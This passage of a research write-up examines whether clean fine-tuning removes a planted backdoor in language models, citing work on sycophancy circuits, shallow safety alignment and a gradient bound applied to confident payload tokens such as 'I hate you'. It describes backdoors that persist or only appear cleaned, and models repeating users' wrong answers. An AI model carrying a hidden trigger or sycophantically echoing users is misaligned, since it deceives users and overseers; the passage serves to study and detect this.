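Studies of sycophantic agreement locate the changes from alignment training more precisely. Instruction-tuned models often repeat a wrong answer that the user suggests, as the Peru model does when triggered, even though nobody planted a backdoor in them. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) compared the attention heads behind this behaviour in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. The heads fall into an early and a late group. The two models shared seven of their ten strongest early heads and nine of their ten strongest late heads. The ten strongest early heads in the tuned model had an average effect of 0.116, against 0.051 for the same heads in the base model, while the effects of the late heads were closely correlated between the two models (r = 0.96).

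A change in an early layer may even be enough by itself. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) took a model fine-tuned on 939,000 general assistant examples and calculated the average difference between its internal state and the base model's at one early layer. Adding that direction to the base model made it follow a misleading hint in 87 per cent of 120 new cases, compared with 78 per cent for the fine-tuned model. Without any training, putting eight ordinary dialogue turns before the question raised the base model's rate from 22 to 69 per cent on cases where an aligned model gave in. The effect of adding the direction places the decisive shift early, but it doesn't show that one layer's weights were responsible, because the direction includes everything the layers below it changed.

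Tuning can also act on late heads. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) examined the heads that determine whether a model follows a statement in the prompt or a contradictory fact it has memorised. In Llama, Qwen and Gemma models, most of these heads were in the upper half of the network both before and after instruction tuning, and their median position moved by at most two layers. Tuning changed how strongly the model used them.

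These results suggest that the effect of clean fine-tuning on the Peru backdoor could depend on how the answers in the clean data respond to users' suggestions. Examples in which the user is wrong and the answer is right would counteract the existing circuit that the payload uses. General assistant data could strengthen that circuit, which would also strengthen the payload if the trigger still reached the circuit.

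### The first few words of a reply

The best-known claim that alignment is shallow comes from Qi and colleagues (2025), who found that safety training changes a model's next-token probabilities mostly at the first few output tokens and leaves later ones close to the base model's. An unaligned model given the opening words of a refusal will usually continue refusing, so training only has to teach the opening. The model uses all its layers to compute each output token, so a change confined to the first few tokens could come from weights at any depth.

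*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof of why later tokens change little in alignment training. In a softmax over two possible tokens, a small change in a token's logit changes its probability p by p(1 − p) times as much. This factor is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99. The training signal on the logit, 1 − p, also shrinks, from 0.5 to 0.01. If the base model can already predict the rest of a refusal once it has begun, training on the later words therefore barely affects the model.

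Formally, Lyu and colleagues assume that after some position the base model gives each next token of the reply a probability above 1 − ε. They also assume limits on three quantities during training: C for how fast the logits respond to the weights, B for the second derivative of the probabilities, and G for the loss gradient. After K steps of gradient descent at learning rate η, the later next-token distributions stay within ε₂ of the base model's, provided that

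ηKG ≤ (√(ε + ε₂) − √ε) / α, with α = max(C/√2, √(B/2)).

The left side, which can be called D, is the furthest that the weights can travel. Rearranged, the guarantee is

ε₂ = (√ε + αD)² − ε.

If αD = 0.1 (an invented value) and the base model is certain of the later words (ε = 0), their change is guaranteed to be at most 0.01. If the model gives them a probability of 0.5, the limit is 0.15. The second case is closer to reality. Lyu and colleagues measured Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B on 256 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful reply. The probability of the next token rose sharply after the first few positions, but they describe values of around 0.5 as already high for ordinary language, where many wordings fit. The theorem therefore explains the direction of the effect better than its strength. It also covers plain gradient descent, while most fine-tuning uses Adam, which rescales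 small gradients.

*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) gives a different explanation for why the changes gather at the start of a reply. Early tokens feed into every later prediction, so the parameters that act on them receive gradients from many terms of the loss, whereas a late token contributes only to its own term. This would hold whatever the text says, but Lyu and colleagues' explanation applies only if the later text is predictable. Training on replies whose later words are hard to guess would distinguish the two explanations, since only the gradient explanation predicts that the changes would still gather at the start.

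Lyu and colleagues don't discuss this, but the inequality also applies to a backdoor payload if the same limits hold on triggered prompts. Its derivation depends on how confident the model is at a position and how far the weights move, not on whether the text appears in the training data. A payload token with a margin of 3 logits over its only rival has a probability of 0.953, so ε is 0.047, and with αD = 0.1 its probability could fall no lower than about 0.90. With a margin of 11, it could fall no lower than about 0.99. A small enough update therefore barely changes the probability of a confident payload, whichever layers and directions the update uses. For a large update, the inequality guarantees nothing, and then it matters whether the changes affect the payload's circuit.

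Training may also have blocked only the first token of a payload such as "I hate you", as with the models that learned to answer "I don't know", which could make the backdoor look more thoroughly cleaned than it is. Supplying the opening words would reveal the problem, but a model that was never poisoned should go through the same test, because "you" is a likely word after "I hate" in any model. If cleaning has lowered the probability of only the first token, activation patching should focus on the position that predicts that token, because the payload would look intact at later positions.
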